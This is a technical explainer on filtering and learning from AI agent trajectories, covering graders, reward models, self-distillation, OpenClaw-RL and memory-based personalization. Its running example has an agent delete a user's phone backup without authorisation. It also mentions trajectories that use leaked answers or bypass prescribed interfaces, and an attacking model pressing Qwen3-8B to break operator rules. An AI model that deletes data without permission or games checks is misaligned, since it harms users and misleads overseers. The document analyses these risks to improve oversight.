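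The same grader selected the training data and helps decide whether an attempt passes, since a pass requires a process score of at least 0.60. Some of the gain could therefore come from a style that the grader scores highly. However, the average task score doesn't depend on the process grader, and it rose by 0.08 to 0.09 over random selection for all three models, so the agents seem to have become better at the tasks. The test set also includes tasks adapted from WildClawBench, one of the collections used for the training data. Any overlap may have raised the scores of both trained versions, but it is less likely to explain the difference between them, because both sets of trajectories came from the same pool.

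The filter would do less well on the deletion of the phone backup. If the grader gave the deletion zero and the other five steps of the invoice task 0.8 each, the average would be 4.0 ÷ 6 = 0.667, still above the threshold. A rule based on the lowest step score would then reject the trajectory. But the grader would be unlikely to give the deletion a zero, because deleting a 41 GB file is an efficient way to free disk space and none of the four scores covers authorisation.

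One of Wu and colleagues' test tasks does check for permission. It asks the agent to delete all to-do items with "Test" in the title, and the agent gets a task score of zero if it deletes them without first listing them and asking for confirmation. For the training data, however, they took the verdict on each outcome from the collection that the task came from, so they did not use this safety rule to choose which trajectories the smaller models learned from.

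Grading adds about 21% to the text the models have to read, compared with only doing the tasks. A company that already runs thousands of tasks can afford this, and it costs much less than having people read the trajectories.

### Combining behaviour and outcome

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of using only one kind of filter. Their agent has a few hours of computing time to raise a small language model's score on a test. The behaviour filter removes trajectories with known bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training settings without examining any failures. The outcome filter removes those in which the small model did not improve. Gao and colleagues trained three versions of an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and ran each on 12 combinations of three small models and four tests. An agent scores 0 if the small model does not improve and 100 if it matches the version that the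 model's own developer trained to follow instructions.

| Test that the agent had to improve on | Behaviour filter only | Outcome filter only | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (BFCL) | 46.23 | 32.62 | 95.05 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 47.50 | 39.88 | 69.49 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 28.90 | 27.89 | 48.62 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 0.00 | 4.12 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **30.66** | **26.13** | **53.29** |

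The same agent scored 5.80 before any of this training, so each filter helped on its own, and using both helped far more. The amount of data probably doesn't explain this, because if all three training sets came from the same pool, the set that passed both filters can't have been the largest. But each test score averages only three runs, and more than half of the combined filters' advantage over the behaviour filter alone comes from the function-call test.

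Success is also easier to measure in language model training than in errands. A program can measure whether a model has improved, so the outcome filter works with accurate labels, but a personal agent often has only a thank-you or silence as evidence of success. The general lesson that checking behaviour and checking outcomes catch different faults probably carries over to personal agents better than the size of the effect does.

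Experiments by Jin and colleagues point to the same conclusion, although they tested training methods and rewards, not filters. The agent's overall score was 70.42 without reinforcement learning, 65.35 when reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer, and 73.68 when it also rewarded the steps. A version trained only on single steps, such as choosing the next action, and not on complete trajectories scored 37.78, even though a judge could trace 95% of the claims in its answers to evidence.

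Developers can also reduce the need for filtering by giving the agent better instructions while they collect data. Gao and colleagues compared 100 trajectories from their basic setup with 100 collected after adding warnings about common mistakes. The share that passed filtering rose from 42% to 56%.

### Whether to keep mistakes

Fine-tuning trains an agent to imitate everything in its data, including mistakes, which is a reason to remove every trajectory that contains one. However, an agent trained only on flawless trajectories never sees how to recover from failures, which are common in daily use.

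Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, chose to keep many of the mistakes. They built 1,535 tasks for agents that work through a command line, collected two trajectories per task from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had another language model, GPT-5.6-luna, review each one. The reviewer reads the whole conversation but doesn't receive the final score or a label for success or failure. It applies three criteria:

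- **Validity.** The record has to be coherent enough to connect decisions with their results. The reviewer rejects trajectories that rely on leaked answers, manipulate internal state without authorisation or bypass the interfaces that the task prescribes.
- **Progress based on evidence.** The agent has to act on what it finds in files, error messages and test results. Ruling out an approach that doesn't work counts as progress.
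- **Training value.** The steps have to build on one another. Waiting and mechanical repetition earn no credit, however long the trajectory.

The filter keeps a trajectory that meets these criteria even if the agent never finished the task. It kept 2,852 of the 3,070 collected. In a separate sample of 100 tasks, the same model completed 50%. If that rate held for the whole collection, about 1,535 trajectories failed. Even if all 218 that the filter removed were failures, at least 46% of the training data would have come from tasks the agent didn't complete.

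A stricter filter that discarded every trajectory with a failed check would lose some good demonstrations of how to respond to a failure. Zou and colleagues describe an example from a simulated care home, where the agent had to keep updating a staffing plan as residents and staff changed. A check showed that two groups had workloads of 19 and 17, above the limit of 15, and that a task reserved for licensed staff was missing. The agent confirmed the figures with a separate query, moved some of the residents, added the missing task and ran the check again.

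After training on this data, Qwen3.5-27B improved from 41.6% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and from 5.5% to 17.2% on AutomationBench, which covers business software. The researchers compared their training tasks with 3,251 test problems and found no copies. The results show that a model can learn a lot from data that includes many failures, but the filter's contribution is unclear because the main comparisons vary the model that produced the data, the size of the trained model and the number of trajectories, but not the filter.

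Zou and colleagues don't count an error against a trajectory if the agent recognises it, returns to a valid state and keeps making progress. A mistyped command fits this description. The deleted phone backup doesn't, because the agent never noticed a problem and had no other copy to restore from. A filter for personal agents therefore needs to treat a mistake that the agent repaired differently from one that nobody could repair, even if both trajectories end with a satisfied user.

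As a compromise, the developer can keep the failed command in the record but mask it, so that the model learns the repair without learning to make the mistake. In the formula for fine-tuning, this replaces the single value $k(\tau)$ with a separate value for each action. Masking requires a judge that can identify which step was wrong, which is harder than judging the trajectory as a whole.

The choice matters even more with real users, who pushed back in nearly half of the Claude Code turns in SWE-chat. A filter that dropped every trajectory with an objection would leave mostly short ones and remove most of the examples in which an agent responds well to a correction, as the agent did when it merged the folders for Hale & Co. and Northgate.

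### Comparing attempts and asking people

A developer can also run the same task several times and keep the result that the attempts agree on. This takes at least twice as much computation as a single run, but the developer doesn't need to know the correct answer. Suppose an agent files an invoice correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Two attempts are then both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Even if two wrong attempts always chose the same wrong folder, a folder that both attempts agreed on would be right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%.

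Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a second attempt often adds information. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.4% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 46.7% on all three. It therefore also failed at least once on almost four in ten of the tasks it passed, which a single success would not have revealed.

Agreement between attempts doesn't reveal a mistake repeated in every attempt. If nothing in the mailbox shows that Hale & Co. and Northgate are the same firm, the agent will create two folders each time, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The method also works only for tasks the agent can do in a copy, such as sorting files or drafting a reply. The agent can't send three versions of an email to see which works best.

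Human review is the most expensive filter, so developers tend to have people check the model that grades trajectories instead of the trajectories themselves. Wu and colleagues had experts write grading guides for 40 tasks, and a language model used these to produce guides for the rest. Three people then scored 50 turns by hand, and their average scores correlated at 0.912 with the model's. The agreement is close, but 50 turns are few compared with some 20,000 trajectories. The people also used the same guides as the model, so their agreement shows that the model applied the guides correctly but can't show whether the guides left out something important.

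A reviewer who reads the invoice trajectory without a scoring guide might well stop at the phone backup and ask whether the owner wanted it deleted. But reading other people's mailboxes raises privacy problems, and few companies could afford to do it for every task. Reviewing a random sample is more realistic. The sample should include rejected trajectories as well as kept ones, so that reviewers can check whether the filter discards too much good work. Developers can review further samples before they release the trained agent.

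### When two judges miss the same thing

A judge's mistakes can let flawed trajectories into the training data. Suppose, for example, that 600 of 1,000 trajectories are sound and 400 are flawed, and that a judge passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. It keeps 540 sound and 80 flawed trajectories, so about 13% of the trajectories in the training data are flawed.

| | Sound | Flawed | Total kept | Share flawed |
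|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| One judge | 540 | 80 | 620 | 13% |
| Two judges with independent errors | 486 | 16 | 502 | 3% |
| Two judges with the same blind spot | 486 | 80 | 566 | 14% |

If the second judge's errors are independent, it passes 20% of the 80 remaining flawed trajectories, which leaves 16. If it has the same blind spot, it passes all 80. It still rejects a tenth of the sound trajectories, so the data end up slightly worse than with one judge. In general, a judge that passes a share *s* of the sound trajectories and a share *f* of the flawed ones changes the ratio of flawed to sound as follows:

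$$\frac{\text{flawed}}{\text{sound}}\ \text{after} = \frac{\text{flawed}}{\text{sound}}\ \text{before} \times \frac{f}{s}.$$

If the judges' errors are independent, *f*/*s* is 0.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.22 for both. For flaws that neither judge can detect, the second judge's *f* is 1, so its ratio is higher.

Repeating the training loop with the same judge has the same effect as adding a judge with the same blind spot. If the new model makes mistakes at the same rate as its training data, 13% of its trajectories are flawed, all in the way that the judge can't detect. The judge passes all of these and 90% of the sound ones, so the flawed share of the training data rises to 14%, then to 15% in the next round. The agent still appears to improve, because the mistakes that the judge can detect disappear from the data.

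Using a different language model as the second judge may not make its errors independent of the first judge's. Wu and colleagues had four models grade the same trajectories, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.81, with the highest (0.871) between two versions of Gemini. They take this as a sign that the grading guides affect the scores more than the choice of judge does. If so, all four judges probably miss whatever the guides leave out. A judge that looks at different evidence is more likely to make different mistakes. For the invoice task, a simple program could list every deletion and look for an earlier message in which the user approved it. It would flag the deletion of the phone backup however good the rest of the work looked.

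The developer can't use the number of kept trajectories to tell which row of the table applies, because both pairs of judges keep between 500 and 570. A person who checked 100 of the kept trajectories would find about 3 flawed ones with one pair and 14 with the other.

### Tasks without a known answer

Three of these four filters depend on a known answer or a measurable result. Wu and colleagues require the correct outcome for each task, and their software also uses the reference solution to write the grading guide. Gao and colleagues use a test score. Jin and colleagues start from questions with known answers, and a judge scores the agent against those answers during reinforcement learning. A request to sort someone's invoices comes with no known answer or measurable result, so a developer has to build a substitute from weaker evidence.

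| Substitute | What it can show in the invoice task | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final state reported by the tools | The agent saved 34 files and freed 47 GB. | An invoice in the wrong folder |
| Checklist written from the request before the work begins | Every supplier has a folder, and every invoice is in one. | Anything the user didn't think to mention |
| Agreement between attempts in a copy | The agent files the same invoice in the same place each time. | Two names for one firm |
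| The user's later behaviour | The user corrected the duplicate folders and kept the rest. | Results that the user never looked at |
| Search of the record for permission | Nobody approved the deletion of the backup. | Permission given outside the record |

The review by Zou and colleagues is the closest model for private tasks, because the judge has no information about whether the agent succeeded. It can check whether the agent ignored error messages or repeated a failed command, as it could in a private session. But the instructions for their tasks state the goal and the limits, so the judge can identify violations. Users often leave out such details, as Tang and colleagues found in coding sessions.

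All four groups also trained smaller models on trajectories that strong models had produced on prepared tasks. None of the trajectories came from a person's daily use, and none of the groups tested whether a filter still works when the agent learns from its own output over many rounds. Tang and colleagues did filter material from real coding sessions, by checking a language model's list of complaints against quotations. That was easier, though, because the check only had to confirm objections that users had put into words.

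To test the filter directly, researchers could ask users to review a random sample of their own real sessions action by action, including actions they had not known about. The researchers could then count the flawed trajectories the filter kept and the sound ones it discarded. They could also train one model on the filtered sessions and another on the same number chosen at random, as Wu and colleagues did, and have users compare the two models without knowing which was which.

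## Changing the model's weights from user replies and tool results

Fine-tuning on kept trajectories only makes the recorded actions more likely. To make a bad action less likely, a developer has to use the user reply or tool result that followed it. The two main methods are process reward models, which turn that reply or result into a score for the whole action, and hindsight distillation, which trains the model to answer as it would have if it had already seen the user's correction.

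### Scoring an action by what followed

Wang and colleagues use both methods in OpenClaw-RL, which trains the model behind an OpenClaw agent while people use the agent. The scoring has four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the training server receives what came next, such as a tool result or the user's reply.
2. The process reward model reads the action and what came next. It votes +1 if the action worked, −1 if it was wrong, incomplete or unwanted, and 0 if the evidence is unclear.
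3. It votes several times, and the majority becomes the reward.
4. Training makes every token of the action more likely after a +1 and less likely after a −1. A 0 has no effect.

Wang and colleagues have no repeated attempts to compare, so they use the reward itself as the advantage, with zero on the judge's scale as the baseline instead of a group average.

Repeated votes remove some of the judge's random mistakes. If a judge were right 79% of the time, like the model that labelled pushback in SWE-chat, a majority of three independent votes would be right 89% of the time. But votes from the same model share its systematic mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

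The instructions for OpenClaw-RL's judge count a request for a change as negative, along with any repeated or rephrased request. A tool result without an error counts as positive. For the invoice task, they would probably produce these rewards:

| Action | What came next | Likely reward |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | 34 messages | +1 |
| Save the attachments, one folder per supplier | 34 new files | +1 |
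| List the largest items on the disk | The phone backup and the installers | +1 |
| Delete both | 47 GB free, no error | +1 |
| Report the result | Thanks, and the correction about Hale & Co. and Northgate | −1 |
| Merge the two folders | Confirmation | +1 |

The deletion of the phone backup can earn a +1 because the judge for personal agents sees only the action and the message after it, not the user's original request. The software pairs each action with whatever directly follows it, so the correction gives a −1 to the report, which was accurate, while the decision to open two folders for one firm keeps its +1. A judge that read the whole session could give the −1 to the mistaken decision instead, but it would have far more text to read for every vote.

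### Rescoring an answer with the correction in view

A single score also applies equally to every token in an action. If a user rejects an email because of its greeting, a −1 lowers the probability of the whole email. Hindsight distillation instead gives each token its own value. Kleine Buening and colleagues' version, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), needs no judge.

One of their examples is a user who asks for a YES or NO answer to the question of whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only YES or NO. SDPO then works as follows:

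1. The log supplies the conversation so far (*x*), the model's answer (*y*) and the user's next message (*o*).
2. The model computes how probable each token of its answer was, given only the conversation.
3. The software adds the user's next message to the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. It computes the probability of each token in the old one again.
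4. Training raises the tokens that became more probable and lowers those that became less probable.

Given the objection, "YES" is still a good way to begin but the words after it are not, so training can discourage those extra words without discouraging the answer.

The advantage of the token at position *i* is the difference between its two log-probabilities:

$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

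where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. Suppose an agent writes an email that opens with "Hey" and ends with "Regards", and the user asks for a more formal version. If the probability of "Hey" falls from 0.60 to 0.15, its advantage is ln(0.15 ÷ 0.60) = ln 0.25 = −1.39. If "Regards" rises from 0.20 to 0.50, its advantage is ln 2.5 = +0.92.

The same idea can be written as a loss, the quantity that training reduces:

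$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 if they are identical. The bar over the second π means that training treats the better-informed version of the model as a fixed target and moves only the ordinary version toward it. At each position, the divergence is the average of $-A_i$ over all the tokens the model might have written there. Kleine Buening and colleagues use only the token the model did write, which is simpler, and prove that the resulting update is the same on average.

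The method also handles replies that contain no feedback. When a user asked for a project email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout, so the model would have learned almost nothing from that turn. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues sometimes saw slightly positive advantages after a change of subject. In those cases the method slightly reinforces the earlier response, which is a weak form of counting silence as success.

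### The link to the user's hidden reward

Developers often describe the aim of this kind of training as maximizing a reward *r* that represents what the user wants and that nobody can observe directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that SDPO relates to this reward under two assumptions, which they call idealized. The first is that users tend to send the messages that have a high reward:

$$p(o \mid x, y) = \frac{p(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y,o)}}{Z(x,y)},$$

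where $p(o \mid x)$ is how likely the message is before anyone knows the answer and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second is that the model uses the message as a statistician would use evidence, following Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y \mid x, o) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, p(o \mid x, y)}{p(o \mid x)}.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second, taking logarithms and averaging over the messages the user might send gives

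$$\mathbb{E}_o\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y).$$

The left side is the advantage of a whole answer, but the answer with the highest advantage need not have the highest reward, because *Z* also depends on the answer. Suppose praise and complaints are equally likely before the answer is known. Under the two assumptions, an answer that draws praise 90% of the time has an average advantage of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37, and so does an answer that draws complaints 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a complaint is evidence that the answer was probably of the kind people complain about.

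The real model does something more useful, because its prompt presents the message as guidance for a better answer. SDPO therefore depends on how well a model can follow feedback, and experiments support it more than this derivation does.

### Results on real conversations

In the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on WildFeedback, about 3% of the real conversations in WildChat, selected because users gave some sign of feedback in them. The 14,000 conversations with follow-up messages supplied about 50,000 interactions for training, each containing the recent history, one answer and the user's next message.

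| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (answer quality) | IFEval (following exact instructions) | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (mathematics and programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Qwen3-4B improved the most in answer quality, but its score on the hard prompts fell. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the feedback signal is weaker or less stable in smaller models and in those with less training in following instructions. They report no margins of error for these scores, so the smallest gains may be noise.

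To check that the improvement from training on users' replies didn't come from imitating the recorded answers, they also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B directly on those answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Some of the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model that does worse on many of the tests, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

Selecting conversations that contained feedback helped but wasn't essential. Trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved from 49.3 to 50.7 on AlpacaEval, although it fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on the hard prompts.

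The experiments above involved neither tools nor a particular user. To test personalization, Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users with fixed writing preferences, such as short, casual summaries. A judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When the simulated user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in sequence, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones.

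Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results for self-distillation with other models in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*. The trained models won between 84.5% and 89.0% of comparisons with their untrained versions. But they object that training on raw conversations leaves it unclear which preferences the model has learned and whether those preferences will carry over to new situations. In their method, the model first writes down its guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises them as evidence comes in. Both the ordinary and the better-informed version of the model see these notes during training. The method beat plain self-distillation by 0.4 to 6.5 points in all nine combinations of model and test when a summary of the conversations was added to the notes.

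Hwang and colleagues also tried the notes without training. When predicting which flight a user would choose from that user's earlier choices, three untrained models were right 40% to 42% of the time. Adding the notes to the prompt raised this to between 42% and 48%, and training with the notes raised it to between 62% and 76%. However, the training data came from 624 users, so part of the gain may come from learning how people choose flights in general.

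### Corrections that the model can't learn from

Hindsight distillation works best when the correction concerns something the model could already do, such as writing more formally. It's riskier when the correction contains a fact the model didn't have. Given the correction that Hale & Co. and Northgate are the same firm, the model would put all their invoices in one folder straight away. Training it to do the same without the correction could teach it this one fact, or it could teach it to merge similar suppliers on a guess. Learning to check the tax number first would be more useful than either.

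In their experiments with tool-using agents, Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the judge to identify the step the agent missed, without giving any hint that repeats a tool's output or includes a number found only in it. Their instructions for personal agents are looser. They tell the judge not to expect the agent to have known a tool's output in advance, but set no such limit on facts that come from the user.

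*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) reports that training can collapse when the target depends too much on information the model lacks. The experiments gave one version of Qwen3-4B written instructions for tasks that take many turns, then trained the ordinary version, which had no instructions, to match it. The model's entropy, which is higher when it spreads probability more evenly over possible tokens, rose from 0.009 to 1.27 within 12 training steps. Its score on validation tasks fell from 0.133 at step 5 to zero at step 15. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning to the distillation did not prevent the collapse, but reinforcement learning alone kept the entropy stable. The paper's explanation is that the model could not reproduce the informed behaviour without the instructions, so it spread its probability over many tokens and its output degenerated.

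*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews work on mathematical reasoning and finds that the main danger there is that the range of solution paths a model can produce gradually narrows.

The form of a correction matters as well as its content. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with three kinds of feedback. The version that received only a reward for a correct final answer got 19.7% of its answers right. The version shown a complete reference solution in hindsight got 30.6%, and the version shown its own solution with the wrong steps corrected got 35.8%. The reference solution used different wording and sometimes a different approach, so it lowered the probability of almost every token in the model's solution, even when that solution was entirely correct. The step-by-step correction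 mainly lowered the probability of tokens around the mistake.

The test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy compared the versions by each one's best score on them during training. Still, the mechanism probably applies to email too. A user who sends back a complete rewrite gives the model something like the reference solution, and training may discourage sentences the user had no objection to. A comment like "The second paragraph is too stiff" should have a narrower effect. Kara and Ersoy found that even approval could have the wrong effect, since the tokens of a step tended to become less likely when the feedback called the step correct without repeating its text.

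### How OpenClaw-RL combines the two methods

Scores are available after most actions but contain little information, while corrections are rarer and more detailed. "Thanks, looks good" can produce a reward but gives no indication of what to change. OpenClaw-RL therefore adds the two losses for each token:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = w_1\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{reward}} + w_2\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{correction}},$$

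with both weights set to 1. If the judge finds no useful correction, the second term is zero.

Four processes run at the same time so that the user never has to wait for training. One serves the model to the agent, one runs the agent's environment (for a personal agent, the user's device), one judges past actions, and one updates the weights. In the personal-agent experiments, an update began whenever 16 new samples had accumulated, and the serving process switched to the new weights at set points. Background calls, such as those that organize the agent's memory, produce no training data. The setup used eight GPUs for a model with 4 billion parameters: four for training, two for serving and two for judging.

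SDPO puts the user's message straight into the prompt, but OpenClaw-RL's judge first condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences. The judge writes three candidate hints, and the software picks the one that changes the model's predictions least. At each position in the old answer, it compares the model's four most likely tokens with and without the hint and counts how many appear in both lists. It then uses the hint with the highest total over the whole answer. This avoids hints that change nearly every prediction, which produce extreme values and unstable training. It may also favour a mild hint over a more accurate one that asks for a bigger change.

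The correction loss then uses all four of the model's likeliest tokens at each position, including those it didn't write. For the greeting of the email that the user found too informal, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Probability without hint | With hint | Log of the ratio | After the clip | Weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −1.00 | 0.63 | −0.63 |
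| Dear | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.92 | +0.92 | 0.21 | +0.19 |
| Hello | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.69 | +0.69 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| Hi | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The clip keeps each log ratio between −1 and +1, so a single surprising token can't dominate an update. The weight is the token's original probability divided by the sum of the four original probabilities, for instance 0.60 ÷ 0.95 = 0.63. This weighting concentrates training on the tokens the model is likely to use. A second clip, standard in reinforcement learning, limits how far one update can move any token's probability.

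Wang and colleagues tested these parts separately. The agent needed an average of 10.3 sessions to learn a simulated user's preferences with four tokens per position, 20.2 with two, and 31.0 with only the token that the model had written. Using more than four made little difference. With a larger model, the agent needed 16.1 sessions when the software picked the hint at random and 12.5 when the software chose by overlap. In a separate tool-use experiment with a looser clip of 2, about a fifth of the answers ended up so long that they were cut off. Without the clip, half were cut off.

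### How many sessions the agent needed

The personal-agent experiment simulated three users working with school arithmetic problems. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written and had no bold type, numbered lists or boxed results. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments of at least 100 tokens. A teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases like "well done!". Qwen3-32B generated the users' messages, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B was both the agent's model and its judge.

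Each session began with a fixed request that didn't mention the preference, so the agent could satisfy the preference in its first response only if it had learned from earlier sessions. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the agent's first response was right in three consecutive sessions, and averaged the count over five trials. They compared weight training with Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store lessons outside the model.

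| | Combined method | Reward only | Correction only | Mem0 | Cognee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Users share one model** | | | | | |
| Student | 11.6 | 15.4 | 30.8 | 13.6 | 14.6 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 12.0 | 34.0 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.8 | 24.4 | 14.2 | 14.8 |
| Average | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| **Each user has a separate model** | | | | | |
| Student | 19.2 | 22.8 | 34.6 | 13.4 | 15.6 |
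| Teaching assistant | 11.8 | 22.4 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 14.8 |
| Teacher | 14.0 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| Average | 15.0 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

With a shared model, training the weights took about four fewer sessions than Mem0, probably because each user benefited from the others' sessions, which the memory systems made little use of. The three preferences were also compatible, since each applied to a different kind of task. If two teachers had wanted opposite styles for the same kind of comment, sharing a model might have slowed both down.

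The lower half of the table applies to an agent with a single user, and there the combined method and Mem0 are practically tied at 15.0 and 15.1 sessions. They are tied only on average, since weight training was faster for the teaching assistant and the teacher but slower for the student. Five trials with no reported spread can't show which method is quicker. Speed alone therefore gives one person no reason to run eight GPUs when a memory system needs no training. Wang and colleagues point out that stored notes lengthen the agent's prompt while changed weights do not, which could matter more as the notes accumulate. Fifteen sessions is also a long time for infrequent tasks, since the owner who sorts invoices once a quarter would wait almost four years.

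The ranking of the methods also changed between versions of the paper. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes the first version, which scored how well the student's answers matched the preference. Training on corrections alone did well in that version, raising the score from 0.17 to 0.72 after 16 steps, but it is the slowest method on average in the current one. The two sets of numbers aren't comparable because the measure and the details of the method both changed, but the change in ranking suggests that the relative value of scores and corrections depends heavily on the set-up.

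All three preferences concern style, and a simple program could check each one by looking for bold type, counting tokens or searching for "well done". Wang and colleagues did not report whether the arithmetic and the grading stayed correct as the style changed. The simulated users knew what they wanted, never changed their minds and asked for a revision whenever the agent fell short, while real users often say nothing. It's also not entirely clear what the simulated student wanted, because the instructions in the appendix describe someone who wants the method explained and tell the simulator not to ask for help hiding the use of AI.

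More importantly for personal agents, the tasks involved reading a homework file and adding text to it, and did not test whether the agent would learn when to ask before sending or deleting something. A preference for warm comments shows up in every response, but the owner's wish to keep the phone backup would show up only if the agent asked about it or the owner noticed the loss. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading feedback could poison a model trained this way, and that its weights may encode private information.

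### Learning from tool results alone

OpenClaw-RL can also train agents in environments without a user, where the developer can check the final outcome and run many copies of a task. The reward for a step is then

$$o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j,$$

where *o* is the outcome of the whole task and the $r_j$ are the judge's *m* votes on that step. Because there are eight attempts at each task, the software can compare steps again, and it groups them by their position in the attempt, so that third steps are compared with third steps.

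Adding the votes to the outcome raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that calls tools to solve mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.33 for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, but Wang and colleagues measured this on tasks the agent had trained on. The outcome is also a safeguard that ordinary use lacks. If the judge approves a pointless step because the tool returned no error, failing the task still lowers the agent's reward.

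### Using each attempt more than once

A personal agent produces little data, so it helps to learn as much as possible from each attempt. *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) keeps recent attempts in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly. The agent connects to it as it would to any chat model, while a separate process draws random batches of 32 from the buffer and updates a LoRA adapter, which the system loads into the running model. Training and use each need one GPU. An update takes 5 to 10 seconds and a task takes 30 to 60, so training keeps up with use.

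The drawback of reusing old attempts is that they become less on-policy as the model changes. CLaaS compares each action's probability under the current model with its probability when the agent took it, limits the influence of actions whose two probabilities differ greatly, and discards attempts after a fixed number of updates.

Fallah and colleagues tested it on 100 scenarios in which Qwen3-8B had to follow several rules from its operator while another model, playing the user, tried to make it break them. The attacking model could try up to three times and adapted to Qwen3-8B's responses. A program checked whether Qwen3-8B followed the rules, so the reward didn't depend on interpreting a user's reply. The scenarios were split into five groups of 20, and after each group they tested Qwen3-8B on all five.

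| Method | Success on later groups | Forgetting | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Feedback kept in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (reward only) | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO (reward only) | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| SDPO (feedback in words) | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from the model's best score on an earlier group to its final score on that group. SDPO caused the least forgetting and the largest improvement, nearly tripling the model's success rate after 100 scenarios. Unlike the SDPO used for user conversations, this version uses prepared feedback text that depends on the program's verdict, and the better-informed version of the model changes more slowly than the ordinary one.

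Reusing attempts accounted for much of the gain. When CLaaS discarded each attempt after one update, SDPO reached 45.3%. With a limit of 25 updates per attempt it reached 68.4%, and with 50 it reached 75.2%. REINFORCE++ improved from 31.2% to 43.9% as the limit rose from 1 to 25, but collapsed at 50. Fallah and colleagues attribute SDPO's greater tolerance for old data to its slowly changing target. They also found that too high a learning rate made the model collapse within one or two groups of scenarios, so a system that trains unattended on someone's daily work would need to detect a collapse and stop training.

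The results don't show that storing lessons in weights generally works better than storing them in memory. The prompt-based method stored feedback from past attempts, dropped the oldest when it ran out of space, and performed slightly worse than no learning. A memory system that extracted general lessons might have done better.

The forgetting score covers only earlier scenarios of the same kind. Fallah and colleagues did not measure whether the adapter made the model worse at unrelated work or less helpful to users with ordinary requests. The effect on helpfulness should be tested before anyone uses this set-up for a personal agent, because the feedback after every failure labelled the user's message as an attack, and a personal agent has to take most of its instructions from its user.

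## Keeping lessons in memory and skills instead of weights

The software can store a correction as text in memory or in a skill instead of training on it. This works only if the text covers the right situations and the agent follows it.

### How a correction becomes a note

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe a deliberately simple memory system, PAHF, which keeps separate notes for each user. It works as follows:

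1. A language model decides whether the user's reply contains anything personal worth storing. "Thank you" doesn't.
2. The model condenses the reply into a short note. The software turns the note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The software looks for the most similar existing note. If the two are close enough, the model merges them into a new text that replaces the old note. Otherwise the software adds a new note.
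4. When the next request arrives, the software finds the notes closest to it. The model picks out what matters for the task, and this goes into the prompt.

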